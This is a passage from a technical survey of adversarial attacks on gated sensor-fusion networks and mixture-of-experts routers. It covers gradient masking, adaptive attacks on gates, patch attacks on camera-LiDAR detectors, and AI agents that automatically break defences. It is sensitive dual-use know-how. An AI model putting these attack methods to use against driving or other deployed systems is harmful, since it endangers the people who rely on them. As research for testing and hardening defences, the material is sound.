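| Ordinary joint training | 64.3 | 61.6 | 11.0 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Adversarial training | 65.6 | 63.2 | 36.9 | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 68.2 | 32.7 | 56.0 | 59.1 |

After ordinary training, the network depended mostly on audio, and attacking the audio did nearly all the damage. Its accuracy was lower with attacked audio than with no audio. A gate that detected the attack and dropped the audio would have helped, but accuracy would still have been about 23 per cent because the picture branch was undertrained.

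Yang and colleagues repeated the removal test on a network with sigmoid gates of the kind that Wu and colleagues studied, and found the same weakness. The network's accuracy fell from 66.9 to 20.3 per cent without audio.

CRMT, the training method that Yang and colleagues propose, enlarges the margin of the weaker stream and then adjusts the weights to raise a version of the bound. After this training, the network lost slightly less accuracy without audio than without the picture, so by this measure it no longer depended more on audio. But attacking the audio still lowered accuracy by 43 points, compared with 8 for the picture, presumably because the audio branch remained more sensitive.

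The comparison between streams depends on how changes to the inputs are measured. Audio and image changes of equal Euclidean length may not be equally noticeable or hard to produce. The gap in the table is therefore evidence only about this network under this limit, and a different scale for either stream could widen or narrow it.

### Camera and radar

Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar models on nuScenes, a dataset of real driving with synchronised sensors, and found that the models depended mostly on the camera. Two of the models, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three estimate depth. The researchers applied eight kinds of disturbance to the camera images and three to the radar points, one sensor at a time.

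The table compares the strongest Gaussian blur with the largest radar error, which altered the radar depths by 200 per cent. Each figure is the change from the same model's result without an attack.

| Model | Measure | Camera blurred | Radar depths wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection precision | −25% | −4% |
| CRN | Detection precision | −25% | −8% |
| RC-PDA | Mean depth error | +130% | +21% |
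| Cam&mmWave | Mean depth error | +417% | +13% |
| DORN | Mean depth error | +96% | +17% |

(A second set of results for RC-PDA gives an increase of 92 per cent under blur.)

Blur harmed the depth estimates of Cam&mmWave, the model with a gated fusion module, the most. Even the mildest blur roughly doubled its error, from 2.04 to 4.00. The gate evidently did not compensate for the camera's failure, but the study did not record the gate's values, so it is unclear whether they shifted toward the radar. The model matches radar points to image pixels before the gate, so a blurred image may have degraded the radar features too, leaving the gate with no clean input to favour.

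Removing radar points confirms that these models depend little on radar. When 70 per cent of the points were removed, the depth models' errors rose by only 2 to 4 per cent. Adding a small number of false points slightly improved detection, which suggests that some of the differences are random variation.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the radar results partly to filtering. The depth models use a radar point only if they can match it to part of the image with enough confidence. The detectors generally propose objects from the camera image and keep only radar points that fit a proposal. Learned confidence weights then reduce the influence of doubtful points, and some models fall back almost entirely on the camera.

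Filtering radar points by camera proposals limits what an attacker can do through the radar, but it also limits the radar's ability to correct the camera. If a blurred image produces no proposal for a pedestrian, the filter may discard the radar points that show one. Because the filter relies on the camera, its protection fails when the camera is attacked.

The explanation is plausible but untested, because the study did not measure the effect of switching off the filters or confidence weights. The size of the difference between camera and radar is also uncertain, because blur and radar error have no common scale and four of the five models had different clean scores in the two sets of experiments. A radar attack that used the models' gradients to get past the filters might do much more damage.

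### Attacking the less important sensor

A network's less important stream can still be a useful target for an attacker, because altering it can reduce accuracy more than removing it. Yang and colleagues tested a network on photographs of food with accompanying text. The network depended overwhelmingly on the text. Its accuracy fell from 82.2 to 5.0 per cent without the text, but only to 78.3 per cent without the photograph. A PGD attack on the photograph reduced accuracy further, to 72.8 per cent.

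The evidence from driving is stronger. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six camera-LiDAR detectors through the camera alone, although the LiDAR contributes more to such systems. One of the detectors, BEVFusion-PKU, has a mean average precision of 0.679 on nuScenes with both sensors. Versions trained on one sensor score 0.649 with LiDAR and 0.227 with the camera. Random noise in the LiDAR data also reduced the fusion models' precision more than noise in the images did.

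The attackers first looked for vulnerable parts of the image. They optimised a perturbation together with a mask that controlled where it applied, and penalised large masks so that only the areas with the most effect remained. In four of the fusion models, these areas lay mainly on the objects. In BEVFusion-PKU and a separate design called BEVFusion-MIT, they covered the whole scene, including the road.

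Cheng and colleagues then placed an adversarial patch on the road surface in the image and measured how well each model detected the objects around it. They left the LiDAR data unchanged. The last row is for BEVFormer, which uses only cameras.

| Model | Mean average precision, no patch | With patch on the road |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 |
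| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFormer | 0.519 | 0.514 |

The patch more than halved the precision of BEVFusion-PKU but had almost no effect on four of the six fusion models. This difference may come from how the networks use the camera, since their overall dependence on it does not explain the difference. Both BEVFusion designs take their initial object candidates from fused features, while TransFusion and DeepInteraction take theirs from LiDAR features. False camera features could therefore affect the choice of candidates more directly in the BEVFusion designs.

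A patch on the object worked against all six networks. It lowered the target's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156 and left the detection of other objects nearly unchanged. To test the attack physically, Cheng and colleagues photographed pedestrians on a closed road, with and without a patch, and substituted these photographs for the front camera view in 30 frames of the dataset. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The LiDAR data came from the original recording, in which other people had stood in similar positions, so the experiment did not test the attack on a complete vehicle.

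In Yang and colleagues' terms, a camera can have a lower weight than the LiDAR and still be the easier target if its branch is sensitive enough. Cost matters too, because a printed patch is cheap, whereas falsifying LiDAR data usually takes lasers or specially shaped objects.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, found that camera-LiDAR fusion was usually more robust to an attack on one sensor than a single-sensor network, so the results above do not mean that adding a sensor generally makes a system weaker. The bound suggests that fusion helps because evidence from the clean LiDAR adds to the correct class's lead, which an attack on the camera has to overcome, while a camera-only network lacks that extra evidence.

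The patches on objects only just fit this finding, since they lowered the target's score by 90 per cent in the camera-only BEVFormer and by 69 to 89 per cent in the fusion models. The road patch is an exception, because it left BEVFusion-PKU less precise than BEVFormer. A LiDAR-only detector, by comparison, would be unaffected by a flat printed patch, so adding a camera to one creates a new weakness.

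### Estimating each stream's vulnerability

An attacker with access to the network can estimate directly which stream to target. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, do this from the gradient of the loss. They attack the encoded features xₘ of each stream and limit the change to a fixed fraction λ of the features' length. For a small change in the most harmful direction, the loss rises by about

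λ · ‖∇ₘL‖ · ‖xₘ‖,

where L is now the loss and ∇ₘL its gradient with respect to the features of stream m. The product of the two lengths is therefore the estimate of that stream's vulnerability. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The attack then uses these estimates to divide a shared budget. It scales the estimates to add up to 1, divides them by a temperature T and applies a softmax. A low temperature concentrates the budget on the most vulnerable stream, while a high one spreads it evenly. For example, estimates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with T = 0.5 give shares of 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. To a first approximation, this raises the loss about 25 per cent more than equal shares would.

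Zhang and colleagues compared this attack with ordinary PGD on networks that judge sentiment or humour from video, text and audio, or recognise digits from images and audio. It lowered accuracy by between 0 and about 8 percentage points more than PGD did. The difference was small for networks without defences, whose accuracy PGD had already brought close to zero in most tests. It was largest for a sentiment network with adversarial training, which had an accuracy of 61.7 per cent under PGD and 53.6 per cent under the reallocated attack.

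An attacker must control several streams to reallocate the budget among them. An attacker limited to one stream cannot do this, but could use the same estimates to choose which sensor to attack. However, the estimates apply to encoded features, so they do not show whether altering what a camera or microphone records could produce the harmful change.

VARMAT, the defence in the same paper, adds a penalty to adversarial training that reduces the length of each stream's gradient, penalising the largest gradients most. It does not reallocate the budget. In the sentiment test, VARMAT raised accuracy under a strong PGD attack from 55.8 to 68.5 per cent with one training method, and by 4 to 5 points with the other three.

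Test results support VARMAT's choice to leave the features' length out of the penalty. A version that penalised the full vulnerability estimate lowered that estimate without making the network safe. Under one of the training methods, it reached 72.8 per cent accuracy when the attack altered the features, compared with 65.6 for VARMAT. When the attack altered the inputs instead, its accuracy was 2.8 per cent, compared with 53.7 for VARMAT.

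Zhang and colleagues also tried protecting only the weakest stream. In the sentiment network this was the video, so they trained against attacks on the video alone. With three of the four training methods, the resulting network was less robust than one trained against attacks on every stream, probably because the text and audio remained exposed.

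## Attacks aimed at the gate, and why hard gates can look safer than they are

PGD finds a harmful input by following a gradient. A gate can block that gradient without removing the harmful input, so a gated system may withstand PGD but fail against an attacker who searches another way. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. Gates are prone to it because cutting off a stream's influence also cuts off the gradient through that stream.

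### How a gate hides the gradient

Suppose a car's LiDAR correctly measures 20 metres and a softmax gate gives it a weight of 0.999. An attacked camera reads 40 metres and gets the remaining 0.001, so the fused distance is 20.02 metres. The softmax derivative scales the score gradient by w(1 − w), which is about 0.001 here. By this estimate, raising the camera's score by 1 should add only about 2 centimetres. Falsifying the reading further also looks useless, since each extra metre moves the result by a millimetre.

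But the two scores differ by only 6.9. If the attack raises the camera's score by that much, the weights become equal and the fused distance jumps to 30 metres. Extrapolating from the gradient at the starting point gives a shift of 0.14 metres, but the true shift is 9.98 metres.

A small gradient does not always stop PGD, because many versions use only its sign. The attack fails when the gradient rounds to zero or when larger gradients from elsewhere in the network outweigh it. With the 32-bit numbers that many networks use, a score difference of about 17 is enough to round the larger weight to exactly 1.

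A hard gate goes further. Suppose it keeps the camera if its score is at least 0.5, and the score is 0.3. Small changes to the image then leave the fused distance at exactly 20 metres, so PGD gets no gradient from the gate or from the camera's content. If the gate keeps the camera from the start, the content's gradient passes through normally and PGD works as it would with fixed weights. (Expert selection in mixture-of-experts models is also a hard choice.)

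A random gate gives the attacker noisy gradients. If it keeps the camera with probability 0.1, nine draws in ten, on average, provide no gradient through the camera input.

### Defences that relied on masking

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, all reported to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of them completely and the other partly.

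One of the seven replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that small changes to the image often changed nothing. Combined with adversarial training, it had kept 80 per cent accuracy against an attack its designers built for it. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30 per cent, below the roughly 50 per cent that adversarial training achieves alone. The network had not learned to resist a strong attack because it had trained against a weak one.

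The defence most like a hard gate is k-Winners-Take-All, which *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested along with twelve others. Each layer of the network keeps its largest outputs, a tenth of them in the tested version, and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs are kept, so a gradient is accurate only very close to the image it was computed for. The designers had reported accuracy under attack of 13.1 per cent with ordinary training and 50.0 per cent with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over many randomly disturbed copies of the image, and their attack reduced these figures to 0 and 0.16 per cent.

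They circumvented the other twelve defences too, although the designers of nearly all thirteen had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- an attack with no size limit sometimes fails;
- random sampling finds adversarial inputs that the gradient-based attack missed;
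- a larger size limit does not increase the success rate.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read ballots, found two of these signs. One network kept 16 per cent accuracy under an iterative attack that could change every pixel by any amount. Such an attack could replace the whole image, so accuracy should have fallen to zero. On another network, a one-step attack reduced accuracy to zero while the iterative attacks did not.

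The absence of these signs is weaker evidence than their presence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise treating the list as a sufficient test, because some defences that inject random noise mask their gradients without showing the usual pattern.

### Recovering the gradient

To attack a system with a hard step, the attacker can run the system unchanged but replace the step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient, such as a steep sigmoid in place of a threshold. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in the forward run as well made the attack much weaker or useless, presumably because the attack then targets a different system.

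Smooth substitutes do not break every defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild an image to remove perturbations. One did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the defence, but failed against smooth substitutes and black-box attacks. Another lost little accuracy under the same tests, and the attack that used its true gradients was the strongest or close to it, as expected when a defence does not mask its gradients.

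The attacker handles randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. One of the nine defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers tested it against a small, fixed set of random patterns and reported 32.8 per cent accuracy. Athalye and colleagues optimised over the full range of patterns and reduced the accuracy to zero.

A random gate adds a complication, because its probability of keeping a stream depends on the input. If it keeps stream 1 with probability p and otherwise uses stream 2, the expected output is p h₁ + (1 − p) h₂. When the attacker alters only stream 1, this changes by

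p dh₁ + (h₁ − h₂) dp.

Averaging the gradients of separate draws gives only the first term, because each gradient is computed with the gate's choice held fixed. A tester who uses only this average attacks the content but not the gate. Differentiating the expected output gives both terms.

The attacker also needs an objective that covers the prediction and the weight. If the whole system has a usable gradient, the error of the fused output already covers both, and Tramèr and colleagues advise against extra terms unless they are necessary. If the gate masks its gradient, the tester can add the gate's score:

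maximise L(x + δ) + λ s₁(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here L is the error of the fused output, s₁ is the attacked stream's score before the softmax or threshold, and λ sets the balance. The score usually has a usable gradient even when the weight has none.

An attack with a badly chosen objective wastes the permitted change. One of the thirteen defences had a detector for each class and accepted an image if the predicted class's detector approved it. The designers' attack tried to raise the scores of the wrong classes' detectors in general, though only the predicted class's detector mattered. Tramèr and colleagues raised only that detector's score, and accuracy under attack fell from 30 to 11 per cent. An attack on a fusion system would be wasteful in the same way if it kept raising the camera's score after the gate had accepted the camera.

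The attacker can avoid choosing λ by making the attacked input produce the same internal values as a normal input. Tramèr and colleagues did this against a detector that was supposed to catch 71 per cent of attacks. It caught at most 17 per cent of theirs, and none after they refined the attack. A gate that scores a camera by its features might be open to the same approach. If an attacked image produces the features of a clear picture of an empty road, the gate would give it a normal score even though the content is wrong.

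*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) used a joint objective to test a detector of harmful requests made through text and images. No value of λ produced an attack that both succeeded often and looked normal. The paper infers that the two goals conflict. That may be true, but attacks on dropout-based detectors also seemed to face a similar conflict until Carlini and Wagner changed the objective.

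### Adaptive testing since 2025

Recent work on adaptive testing mostly concerns language models. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises academic evaluations that still use attacks designed without knowledge of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that a defence tested only on a fixed set of attacks should not count as robust.

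An adaptive attacker may not need gradients. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker knows the defence's inputs and decision rules but not its model weights, and improves the attack over up to ten rounds of queries. The equivalent attacker on a gated fusion system would know that low variance increases a sensor's fusion weight, but could observe only how the vehicle responds.

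Adaptive attacks can now sometimes be automated, which Tramèr and colleagues believed was impossible. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that their best group of AI agents, using models from 2025 or earlier, broke 87 per cent of image defences written as exercises and 37 per cent of those taken from real research code. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed new white-box attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *Claudini* argues that every evaluation of a defence should include at least this kind of automated search.

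Such an agent still has no standard procedure to follow. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), no single method for handling masked gradients covers deterministic, random and multimodal systems together, and a gated fusion network can be all three.

### What the attacker knew about UMoE

UMoE (Uncertainty-Encoded Mixture-of-Experts) is the gated camera-LiDAR detector by Lou and colleagues. Both of its experts process every input, so the gate makes no hard choice between them.

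Each sensor has its own detector, whose final part runs ten times with dropout. Every proposed object then gets three numbers. The first is its confidence, and the second is the variance of its box coordinates, adjusted for the size of the box. The third is a *deviation ratio*, which compares the object with correct detections from a validation set. If u is the entropy of the object's class probabilities, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entropy for correct detections, one factor of the ratio is

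μ / (μ + max(0, u − μ − σ)).

With μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.1, an entropy of 0.7 gives a factor of 0.5, and any entropy up to 0.4 gives 1. The other factor similarly penalises low confidence. Neither penalises a detection for being unusually certain, so a false object with very high confidence and very low entropy gets a perfect ratio.

A small expert network turns each sensor's three numbers into 18 features. The gate takes all 36 features and outputs new confidences, which act as the fusion weights but need not add up to 1. A standard fusion network called CLOCs then combines the proposals.

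The largest gains came with a LiDAR detector called PointPillars. The table gives average precision, in per cent, for cars that are easy to detect.

| | Clean images | PGD on camera | Glare on camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without UMoE | 90.42 | 85.48 | 84.59 |
| With UMoE | 89.88 | 88.65 | 89.99 |

Across two LiDAR detectors and three levels of difficulty, the published gains ranged from 0.09 to 3.17 points under PGD attack and from 2.03 to 5.40 points under blinding glare.

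Neither attack used knowledge of the gate. PGD took four steps to increase the camera detector's error, and its objective included neither the uncertainty estimates nor the fused result. The glare was an unoptimised bright spot at a random position ahead of the car. Lou and colleagues suggest that UMoE helped by giving less weight to false camera detections with high uncertainty. An attacker who knew this would try to cause false detections with low uncertainty.

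The compared networks also differ in their detectors, as well as in the gate. UMoE uses detectors retrained with dropout, while the network without UMoE uses ordinary ones. Both apparently received the same attacked images, but Lou and colleagues do not specify which camera detector supplied the gradients used to make them. If it was the ordinary one, the attack on UMoE was transferred from another network. Transferred attacks are usually weaker, so part of the gain might have nothing to do with the gate.

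Another of their tests is better evidence for the gate. With a different LiDAR detector, they fed the uncertainty values straight into the fusion network, without the experts or the gate. Precision under PGD was 85.81 per cent, about 2 points lower than with no uncertainty values and 3.6 points lower than with the full design. The gated structure therefore seems to use the values well, at least against an attacker who ignores it.

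An adaptive attack might still do only limited damage. CLOCs adjusts the confidence of three-dimensional boxes that the LiDAR has proposed. A false camera image could therefore hide a real object or promote a false LiDAR proposal, but it could not create a box where the LiDAR had proposed nothing. To measure the damage, a tester would have to average over the dropout and deal with the flat parts of the deviation ratio. The dropout and flat parts alone might make ordinary PGD through the whole system fail.

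### Two designs from 2026

*FUSIONSENSE* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design with a hard gate. A small classifier beside each of a drone's two sensors, a camera and a depth sensor, decides whether to send that sensor's data on. To create the training labels, the researchers blank out one sensor and check whether the fused decision changes. When the scene contains a vehicle and blanking out either sensor alone makes no difference, they label the depth data to be kept and the camera data to be dropped.

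This cuts energy use by a factor of up to 33 when only 1 per cent of frames contain anything of interest. It also removes the redundancy that fusion is supposed to provide, because in those frames the depth data arrives without a camera image that could contradict it. An attacker who got the depth classifier to drop its frame as well could prevent any data from reaching the fusion network. PGD on the final output might miss this weakness because the gate makes a hard choice, but a tester could directly attack the depth classifier, which is an ordinary small network. Yun and colleagues report savings in energy and data, and do not claim resistance to attack.

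The second design, *Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction*, has a soft gate. The paper supports the gate's robustness by showing mathematically that suppressing an unreliable stream reduces the distortion from it. An adaptive attacker would try to keep the gate open, which the argument does not cover. The gate also divides its score by a temperature before applying a sigmoid, so a low temperature would push the gate towards saturation and make this weakness harder to find with PGD.

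### What a sound test reports

The most informative baseline is the same trained network with its weights frozen at their averages on clean data. Suppose an attacker alters the camera image, and the two versions have the following accuracies, in per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

| Target of the attack | Frozen weights | Working gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 90 |
| Camera encoder | 40 | 70 |
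| Gate | 83 | 78 |
| Encoder and gate | 42 | 30 |

A test that attacked only the encoder would show a 30-point benefit from the gate. The joint attack shows that an attacker who knows about the gate can make it harmful, lowering accuracy to 10 points below the worst result with frozen weights. The attack on the gate alone measures how much harm comes from moving weight while the camera's content stays mostly intact.

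A second baseline, trained from the start without a gate, would show whether the gate changed what the encoders learned. Tramèr and colleagues found such an effect in a defence that randomly masked images and then rebuilt them. The classifier alone kept at least 10 per cent accuracy under attack, while the full defence kept only 13 to 15 per cent. Most of the robustness therefore came from training on damaged images rather than from the rebuilding step.

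The test should also report the weights for attacked inputs, since accuracy alone does not show whether the gate reacted. In *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026), a model for hospital data sharply reduced the weight of corrupted laboratory results but failed to respond properly to severe corruption of heart recordings. A stream's influence in that model depends on both a reliability weight and an estimated variance, so reporting the reliability weight alone would be misleading. Zhou and colleagues also call for future tests that report whether a system relies less on the bad sensor and that include moderate disturbances and kinds of disturbance absent from training.

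Gradient-free attacks use only the system's outputs. If one of them beats PGD, the gradient is probably masked. An earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench* notes that these attacks are often strong enough to break a defence on their own. But like PGD, they can fail against a hard gate, because small changes to a dropped stream leave the output unchanged. To get around this, the tester can give the search access to the gate's score, or start it from an image that already fools the system and move that image towards the original. Attacks copied from a similar network are a poor replacement. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best usually succeed less than half the time.

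Raising the limit on perturbation size tests the attack. If accuracy rises as the limit grows, the search has failed, because every smaller perturbation is still allowed. But when the attacker controls only one sensor, accuracy need not fall to zero even without a limit. If the gate always dropped the camera, for example, the system would keep its LiDAR-only accuracy whatever the camera image contained. A simple check is to replace the camera image with a real one from a different scene. If this lowers accuracy more than the optimised attack does with no size limit, the attack is too weak to support any claim about the gate.

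## Attacks on the router in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each input, or each part of it, to a few of them. This saves computation because a model can have dozens of experts but run only one or two at a time. The router usually acts as a hard gate, so the experts it doesn't choose have no effect on the result. A small change to the input can therefore cause the router to switch from one expert to another.

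### Top-k routing

The router gives each expert a score sᵢ and keeps the k experts with the highest scores. If K is the set of experts it keeps, and hᵢ is the output of expert i, the combined output is

z = Σ wᵢhᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) for the experts in K and wᵢ = 0 for the rest.

The sum over j covers only the experts in K. (Some designs apply the softmax to all the scores first and then keep the largest weights.)

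The table shows four experts with k = 2. Suppose a change to the input raises expert 3's score by 0.04 and leaves the other scores and all the outputs unchanged.

| Expert | Output | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.00 | 0.731 | 2.00 | 0.727 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.269 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.273 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

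Expert 3 replaces expert 2, and the combined output jumps from 12.7 to 23.6. With a soft gate that used all four experts, the output would have moved only from 23.1 to 23.4. The jump would not be much smaller if the two scores started closer together, because its size depends on the difference between the two experts' outputs, which is 40 here, and on the weight given to the second-ranked expert, which is about 0.27.

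As in sensor fusion, the input affects both the content and the weights. But an attack on a camera leaves the LiDAR data intact, whereas experts usually all process the same input. An attacker who alters that input alters what every expert receives, along with the router's scores. No clean stream remains to fall back on, and the best a router can do is choose the experts that the attack affects least. (UMoE is different because it has a separate expert for each sensor.)

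### When sparse models are more robust

The first studies compared sparse models, which run only some of their experts, with dense ones, which process every input with the same full network. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, analysed a soft version of routing, because a sparse model's jumps have no finite slope. For two experts, their upper bound on the slope of the output is

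w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₁w₂ · |h₁ − h₂| · ‖v₁ − v₂‖.

Here Lᵢ is the greatest sensitivity of expert i to its input, and vᵢ is the vector that the router multiplies by the input to get sᵢ. The last term has the same form as the reweighting term for a fusion gate. It is largest when the weights are equal and the experts' outputs differ.

The first two terms can favour a mixture of experts, because each expert has a simpler task. Suppose half the data varies only along one input and half only along another, and the correct slope is 3 in both cases. A single linear model needs both slopes, so its sensitivity is √(3² + 3²) = 4.24. Two linear experts need only one slope each, so each has a sensitivity of 3. In general, E experts can reduce sensitivity by a factor of √E, so 16 experts would be a quarter as sensitive as the dense model.

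This result requires the data to fall into perpendicular groups, each with its own expert, and the experts to have equally large slopes. It also assumes fixed routing, so it does not cover attacks on the router. The advantage shrinks as the groups overlap and can reverse.

Puigcerver and colleagues also tested image transformers in which every second feedforward layer had 32 experts, two of which processed each token. On ImageNet without an attack, the sparse model had an error rate of 17.8 per cent, compared with 19.3 per cent for the dense model. Its error rate also stayed lower under PGD over a wide range of perturbation sizes, with and without adversarial training. The comparison slightly favours the sparse model, which needed 12.4 billion operations per image, while the dense model needed 8.9 billion. A larger dense model with roughly the same accuracy as the sparse one needed 17.9 billion.

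In the first expert layer, PGD attacks changed up to about 20 per cent of the selected experts, and AutoPGD, a variant that adjusts its own step size, changed about 50 per cent. Because the sparse model kept its advantage despite these changes, Puigcerver and colleagues infer that experts with nearly equal scores tend to give similar outputs, so swapping them does little harm.

They also tried to overload some experts by attacking the load-balancing loss, a training penalty that encourages the router to spread inputs evenly. This gave the attacker no significant advantage. However, the attack gave this loss the same weight as in training, and a higher weight might make the attack more effective.

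### Training the router and the experts

*Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported a less favourable result for convolutional networks. In its models, a router in each expert layer chooses one of two experts, each with half of the layer's channels. An attacker can mislead the routers, the chosen experts or both.

Without a defence, the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0 per cent under PGD. Adversarially training only the routers raised it to 37.64 per cent, while an adversarially trained dense network the size of one path through the model reached 47.68 per cent. The router-only figure may be too high, because hard routing choices can hide the gradients that PGD uses.

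Chen and colleagues then examined what the attacks on the router-trained model had changed. The attacks left every expert selection intact in 76.27 per cent of cases, but only 31.74 per cent of all attacks changed neither the selections nor the prediction. About 44.5 per cent of attacks therefore fooled the model without changing any selection, and protecting the router does not help against these.

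Adversarially training the experts as well made the whole model more robust, but the routers became easier to mislead because they had been trained to fit the earlier experts. Chen and colleagues therefore propose AdvMoE, which alternates between updating the routers with the experts fixed and updating the experts with the routers fixed. Each step uses new attacks against the current model.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of two network designs on CIFAR-10 under attack. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. All the networks had adversarial training.

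| Network | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Wide ResNet, PGD | Wide ResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dense network | 50.13 | 44.72 | 51.75 | 45.13 |
| Small dense network | 48.12 | 42.24 | 50.66 | 44.14 |
| Experts, joint training | 45.57 | 40.42 | 46.73 | 41.11 |
| Experts, AdvMoE | 51.83 | 45.13 | 55.73 | 45.89 |

With joint training, the mixture of experts was less robust than even the small dense network. AdvMoE fixed this, but its lead over the full dense network fell from 1.7 and 4.0 points to 0.4 and 0.8 under AutoAttack. Its main advantage is that it needs at most a third of the full network's computation. AdvMoE also worked less well with ten experts, probably because having more possible paths makes the routers harder to protect.

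### Separate attacks on the router and the experts

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, designed some perturbations to change only the routing weights and others to change only the experts' outputs, then applied each to the whole model. The model had four experts, used one at a time, and its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 92.14 per cent.

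| Target of the attack | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Router | 54.67% | 55.20% |
| Experts | 3.11% | 2.95% |
| Whole model | 52.54% | 14.25% |

They conclude that the experts are much more vulnerable than the router, which is a single layer. The last row also shows a flaw in the whole-model attacks. An attacker with full access could reuse the perturbations designed for the experts, so the model's true accuracy under attack is at most about 3 per cent. PGD on the whole model did not find these perturbations, which suggests that the gradient was masked. The router's gradient may have been masked too, so 55 per cent is only an upper limit on accuracy under router attacks.

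Ordinary adversarial training of this model was unstable. At one point, accuracy on clean images fell by more than 20 points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the router switching to an undertrained expert. To fix this, they also train the expert with the second-highest weight to give similar outputs on clean and attacked images. This raised accuracy under whole-model PGD from 53.74 to 69.09 per cent but lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

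Their strongest model averages a robust mixture of experts with an ordinary one, giving the robust one 70 per cent of the weight. It kept 74.62 per cent accuracy under PGD and 54.55 per cent under AutoAttack. Accuracy fell to 45.55 per cent when AutoAttack targeted only the ordinary one, so attacking only the complete system would again have overstated its robustness.

Zhang and colleagues also derive a size below which no perturbation can change the decision. If every expert output lies between 0 and 1 and each expert is equally sensitive for every class, this size is

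lead / (2 Σ(rᵢ + wᵢLᵢ)),

where the lead is the margin of the correct class over its closest rival and rᵢ is the greatest rate at which the router can change weight i. With a lead of 0.6, four experts, rᵢ = 0.5 and Lᵢ = 2, the safe size is 0.075. Fixing the weights would double it to 0.15. But a router that picks a single expert has jumps, so no finite rᵢ describes it, and the guarantee doesn't cover the models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

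A router may also fail to select the most robust expert. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) added expert layers to networks that sort CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes. The layers improved robustness mainly when combined with adversarial training, and networks that used two experts per input were more robust than those that used one.

With one type of load-balancing loss, the router sent most inputs to a few experts. When Pavlitska and colleagues bypassed the router and used a single expert for every input, some experts were more robust than the complete model. The best reached about 25 per cent accuracy under PGD, up to 7.5 points more than a network without expert layers. Those experts probably became robust because they received most of the adversarial training. The comparison with the complete model is fair only if the attack was equally strong against both.

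### A soft gate over nine experts

A soft gate removes the jumps but has to run every expert. *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, December 2025) describes a model with nine experts, one trained on clean images, four on FGSM attacks and four on PGD attacks. A small network computes a softmax weight for each expert from the image. The gate and the experts then train together on a mixture of clean and attacked images.

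On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was 91.19 per cent without an attack and 64.2 per cent under PGD with 100 steps and three restarts. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the figures were 92.35 and 63.69 per cent. Under FGSM on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 82.83 to 41.24 per cent as the perturbation limit rose from 1 to 9 per cent of the pixel range.

The attacks were probably too weak for these accuracies to reflect the model's true robustness. They also left undefended networks with 37 to 48 per cent accuracy at a pixel limit of 8/255, while Chen and colleagues reduced their undefended model to zero on CIFAR-10 at the same limit. Meymani and Razavi-Far argue that gradient masking does not explain their results, since accuracy fell steadily as the attacks became stronger, but a steady fall doesn't rule out masking.

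The attacks followed gradients through the gate and the experts together, and none targeted the gate alone. The "adaptive" version averaged over random draws but took only one, and the model has no randomness after training, so the attack was equivalent to ordinary PGD. A single adversarially trained network kept about 58 per cent accuracy under the same PGD attack, so using nine experts added roughly 6 points. The experiments did not compare the learned gate with equal weights, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the gate.

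### Experts that use different parts of a graph

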